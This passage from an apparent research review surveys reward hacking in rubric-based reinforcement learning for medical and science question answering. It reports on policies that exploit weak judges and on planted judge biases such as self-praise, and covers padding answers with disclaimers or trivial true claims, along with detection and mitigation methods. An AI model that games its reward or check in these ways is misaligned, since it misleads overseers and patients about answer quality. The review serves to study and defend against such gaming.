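In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain of all. They trained Qwen3-14B on the heart-related questions in RaR-Medicine, and gpt-oss-120b judged each criterion separately. Their "variance-aware" rewards preserve partial credit, and one version adds a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of criteria.

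On 500 heart-related HealthBench conversations, the untrained model's accuracy was 36.2%. Training with Gunjal and colleagues' explicit aggregation raised it to 39.6%, and implicit aggregation raised it to 41.2%. Training with the bonus reward raised it to 50.2%, and another variance-aware reward raised it to 49.8%. The paper also reports F1 scores, but they add no information because each equals twice the accuracy divided by one plus the accuracy, which happens when a test counts no true negatives.

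According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the bonus helps because meeting 17 of 18 criteria achieves more than meeting five of five, and a larger reward makes the policy learn more from it. In GRPO, though, all the rollouts in a group share one rubric, so the bonus can matter only if it changes the relative distances between their rewards, such as by rewarding the last few criteria more than the first. The other reward did nearly as well, which also suggests that rubric length isn't the main reason for the gain.

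One clinician reviewed 56 of the trained model's answers and found 61% of them acceptable. According to the abstract, fewer than 2% were unsafe, which means one answer. But the clinician thought that eight answers (14%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further advice, and noted five missed emergency referrals. The lowest of the seven ratings was 2.6 out of 5, for awareness of context. The clinician didn't review answers from the untrained model or from models trained with other rewards, so the review can't show whether the new reward made answers safer.

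### Comparing the gains

These are the gains over a weighted sum with fixed weights, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Policy | Test | Weighted sum | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal Reward | Qwen3-30B-A3B | HealthBench | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| GEAR | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 HealthBench conversations | 56.7 | 62.9 |
| ARL | Qwen3-14B | 1,000 HealthBench conversations | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| POW3R | Qwen3.5-4B | Four rubric datasets | 73.8 | 74.7 |
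| Variance-aware reward | Qwen3-14B | 500 heart conversations | 39.6 | 50.2 |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the training questions, the judge and the scoring can evidently affect the results more than the choice of method. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, the policy in the GEAR row, and it scored about 40 on HealthBench with fixed weights, 16 points less than in Lv and colleagues' study. The figures for POW3R come from Yazdani and colleagues, whose own method, Rubric Response Theory, scored 0.8 points higher. *RAR²* also reported the best result for the method it introduced.

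### Does the number of criteria itself matter?

None of these studies trains the same policy on progressively longer rubrics while keeping the questions and the judge fixed. RubricHub's longer rubrics led to better policies, but those rubrics were also written by newer models.

In the closest experiments, *RAR²* and Yazdani and colleagues randomly removed criteria from the rubrics used in training, and scores fell. But both evaluated answers on the full rubrics, so a policy trained on fewer criteria was at a disadvantage from the start. The results show that training on more of the test's criteria helps, but they can't show how judging errors build up as a rubric grows.

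The *GDPO* paper compares training with two and three rewards, without using a judge. The first two rewarded code that passes its tests and stays within a length limit, and the third rewarded code that runs without errors. On CodeContests, one of four sets of programming problems, adding the third reward cut the share of GDPO's programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%. But GDPO's pass rate fell on all four sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and was no longer clearly higher than GRPO's. If adding a third reward can cause this trade-off when every verdict is correct, a policy trained on 30 judged criteria may well give up some of the harder ones for easier gains.

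## Can a model raise its rubric score without giving better answers?

A model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. It can learn to write answers that the training judge wrongly accepts, or it can meet the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both effects in medicine and science.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which agrees much more often with their reference panel of three frontier models. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded the Qwen model's answers to the same 300 test questions per field. Both used the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between their scores comes from differences in their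 verdicts.

With the weak judge, the training score rose until the end of training or close to it. The panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then stopped improving. With the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score rose together in both fields.

GPT-4.1 also graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

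| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). It still finished well above the untrained model, so even a judge that makes many mistakes can be useful for a short training run.

### How much of the new credit is undeserved

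Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 50 points, and all three panel models reject criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it.

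| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem persisted with larger policies. With the weak judge in medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 20 new points in every interval. Early in training, it also correctly credits 30 new points, so the rate is 20/50 = 40%. Later it correctly credits only 10, and the rate rises to 20/30 = 67%. Stronger evidence of exploitation comes from the medical run in which the training score kept rising while the panel's score fell.

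### How judges give undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into three types. The examples below are invented, for the man with chest pain:

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer the judge wrongly accepts |
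|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells him to call an ambulance and not to drive | "Call an ambulance." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains that delay can damage the heart muscle | "Call an ambulance right away." |
| Accepts a related point instead of the exact one | 29.4% | Names a heart attack as a possible cause | "Chest tightness can come from many heart problems." |

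The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Rubric writers can prevent many errors of the first type by splitting compound criteria, but the other two types are harder to prevent. GPT-5.4 was on the panel and also explained its disagreements with the training judge, so this analysis assumes the panel was right.

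*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the second type directly. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and a criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training, deleting whatever a criterion required and leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82.0% of the criteria it had accepted before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still accepted 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini still accepted 95.0%.

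Some of the original credit was probably undeserved, and deleting text can't change a verdict that never depended on it. The 82.0% therefore overestimates how often the judge misses the removal of content that was really there. But this hardly matters for training, because the policy gets the same reward for leaving the content out in either case.

### When the rubric leaves something out

An accurate judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared final answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. When the three-model panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

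The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. RubricHub had left out negative criteria, which probably contributed to the imbalance.

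During training, the weighted share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add "please consult a doctor" to almost any answer without using medical knowledge. The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a similar gap in a task on coding diagnoses. An answer lists the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid, but it meets all four criteria because the rubric requires only that the code appear somewhere. Physicians' rubrics have gaps too. *When Rubrics Fail* inserted small medical errors into HealthBench answers and found that most of the criteria had nothing to do with the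 inserted error. The criteria covered missed contraindications better than wrong thresholds.

### Should we believe the rubric-free judges?

Judges without a rubric are also biased. Their best-known bias, a preference for long answers, would have favored the trained model, so it can't explain why they chose the shorter answers.

The judges' instructions might penalize longer answers. Under the prompt, a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate, and conciseness is one of the five qualities to rate. The correctness rating also depends on the number of errors, with one or two false claims earning a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. An answer three times as long can therefore get a lower correctness rating even if each of its statements is just as reliable.

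Something like this seems to have happened. As answers to a question met more inclusion criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not (a correlation of −0.01). Factual correctness therefore probably dropped because answers made more claims, not because the claims were less reliable. The extra false claims can still harm a patient, but the extra true ones may help, and no doctor compared the two sets of answers to judge which matters more.

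The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench conversations. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy didn't train on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges didn't see them, so the smaller drop more likely comes from the different questions.

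Each configuration had only one training run, so chance may have affected the size of the drop. But the overall rating fell in all four runs, with completeness improving while correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety got worse. The rating fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 compared with 1.65 in science. It seems safe to conclude that the policy traded brevity and focus for coverage. The 78.4% figure is less certain, because another prompt could have changed how that trade was weighed.

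### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The check then measures how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

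gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more predictable to a model that can see the rubric. Suppose the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, for a gap of −0.4. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −1.1 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

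In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or began to widen again in the middle of training, when the panel's score also peaked. The training judge's score showed no sign of this change. Answers lengthened most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped shrinking, which is evidence against the idea that the gap may shrink because longer, more formulaic answers are easier to predict.

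This check can help decide when to stop training, but the benefit was small here. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was smallest would have given a score at most 0.13% below the panel's best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below it when stopping where the training score peaked.

The gap also can't reveal that a rubric is incomplete, because it compares the policy with a version of itself whose answers are meant to satisfy that same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of questions.

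The same experiment suggests that the training may have required little new medical knowledge, and that much of what the medical policy trained with the weak judge learned may have been which things to mention. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the criteria, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without them.

### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

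A judge's error rate is a poor guide to how much damage its errors will do. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards, most of them in mathematics and code, and concluded that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often errors occur.

Incorrect rewards reduced accuracy much less in a study where the policy couldn't predict them than in one where it could exploit them. In the first, the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In the second, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", which the policy could always write, and accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

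With a real judge, nobody knows in advance which errors a policy can exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the errors themselves. Their reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench:

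| Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Good wishes for the user | 68 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The model scored 42.8 before training, so two of the biases cancelled most of the gain, and the bias towards self-praise left it with a lower score than it started with. A fourth bias, towards a particular format, had no effect on HealthBench because the policy never discovered it. In parallel runs on instruction following, the policy exploited three of the four biases but never discovered the one towards good wishes.

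The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature was already relatively common in good answers early in training. Ordinary training then makes the feature more frequent, and the policy's answers start to earn the judge's extra credit for it. This pattern is plausible but rests on only six runs. Features such as disclaimers, headings and thorough lists often occur in good answers, so a policy trained on rubric scores would learn to exploit a judge's bias toward them early.

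Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking in the training logs without being told which bias they planted. On average, its best version estimated the start of the hacking to within 20 steps. Real judges have many overlapping biases, none with a fixed bonus, so finding when hacking starts in an ordinary training run is probably harder.

### Dropping criteria at random

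A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All 16 rollouts for a question keep the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable, and at least three criteria always count. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

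Researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on HealthBench Hard or on ResearchQA questions that weren't in the training data. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept climbing to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%, by which point every answer hit the length limit.

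These are Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, in percent:

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine the peaks hardly differed (31.2% and 31.5%), so a team that stops training at the peak gains little from dropout there. Dropout mainly reduces the harm from stopping too late.

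The medical gains could also be noise. The largest gain, 3.0 points for Qwen3-4B, comes from the better of two dropout runs with the same settings. The other run scored 23.1%, slightly below the policy trained without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at every model size.

The method works less well when criteria are similar. If two criteria both reward advice to call an ambulance, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, that advice goes unrewarded only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together, so the advice goes unrewarded 50% of the time. This raised the scores Claude gave by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is again for Qwen3-4B in medicine, and it falls to about 0.9 when both runs of each version are averaged.

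Randomly removing criteria (dropout) lowered scores in two experiments described earlier, *RAR²* and Yazdani and colleagues' work on Rubric Response Theory. Those teams used stronger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5, and tested the policies on rubrics like those used in training. Dropout may therefore be worthwhile mainly when a weak judge allows a lot of reward hacking. Too much dropout also harms the policy. At 60% dropout, the largest medical policy did slightly worse than with none.

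### Revising criteria during training

A rubric's writer can't foresee how a policy will misread a criterion, so Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, stops at intervals to look for misreadings in the policy's answers. A language model then proposes a clearer version of one criterion, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts the change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on other answers and a separate review finds that the criterion's meaning hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, but it never lets a minor type outweigh a more serious one.

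The judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, an answer that never asks a question might get 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content, in which case the criterion gets a score of 0.

The table compares MetaRubric with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or change the rubric. PubMedQA consists of yes-no-maybe questions about medical research and is scored without a judge. The HealthBench Hard figures cover only the accuracy axis.

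| Policy | PubMedQA: GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric | HealthBench Hard: GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

Dr. GRPO achieves most of MetaRubric's gain over GRPO without revising anything, including most of the 20.4 points for Gemma on PubMedQA. MetaRubric's lead over Dr. GRPO is at most 1.8 points, from a single training run per setting.

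The revised rubrics were also no better when used from the start of training. Fan and Yoon trained a new Qwen3-4B on the final versions, and it scored 9.0 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. They think revisions help because each one matches the errors the policy is making at the time. That may be right, but a difference this small could also be chance.

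*RARE* (2026) better isolates the effect of revising a rubric, though the task was writing video scripts, not answering medical questions. The experimenters copied a policy partway through training, then trained both copies for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts in all three comparisons. A similar experiment in medicine would take fairly little compute, since it needs only short runs.

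Revisions can also add criteria instead of clarifying old ones. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, the training of the research model DR Tulu adds new negative rules whenever the policy starts to exploit the reward in a new way. This can close gaps that no one anticipated, but only after the policy has begun to exploit them and the training process has detected it.

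### Penalising errors

A yes-or-no verdict treats a missing dose and a dangerous dose the same, since both fail the criterion. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the judge choose among three verdicts, which score 1 for correct, 0 for missing and −1 for wrong. The rubric's writer then doesn't have to predict each mistake, which negative criteria require. Each question also has two general criteria, for factual correctness and appropriateness, which can catch errors that the specific criteria don't cover.

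A further step deals with ties. If all eight rollouts for a question get the same reward, the judge compares them in pairs, and a preference counts only if it stays the same when the two answers swap places. These are the results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | PubMedQA | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 76.4 | 87.3 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 32.7 | 64.8 | 45.3 |
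| Three verdicts | 36.4 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
| Three verdicts and tie-breaking | 39.0 | 71.8 | 74.7 |

The first two rows show that rubric training multiplied the HealthBench Hard score by five, while the policy became worse at PubMedQA and much worse at following instructions. Its scores rose by up to 3.1 points on three of the four other medical tests with fixed answers, so its medical knowledge didn't decline in general. Penalising errors recovered more than half of the loss on PubMedQA and raised the HealthBench Hard score by 3.7 points. The policies trained on yes-or-no verdicts had earned higher rewards during training, which is consistent with their being rewarded for untrue statements.

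However, each row comes from one training run, and the last column suggests that runs vary a lot. Tie-breaking affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups of rollouts, yet the score for following instructions rose by 30 points. So few groups seem unlikely to have caused such a large rise. If much of that rise is chance, the smaller gains from penalising errors need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

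Penalties can also encourage new ways to cheat. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes two that arise when the penalty depends on the share of an answer's claims that are false. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, the model can cut the error rate from 20% to 10% by adding ten true but trivial statements. It can also avoid the penalty by saying as little as possible, which may leave out something the patient needs to know. The Baichuan team therefore weights claims by importance, so that trivial statements no longer dilute a serious error, and introduces the penalty gradually, after the model has learned to reason about the case.
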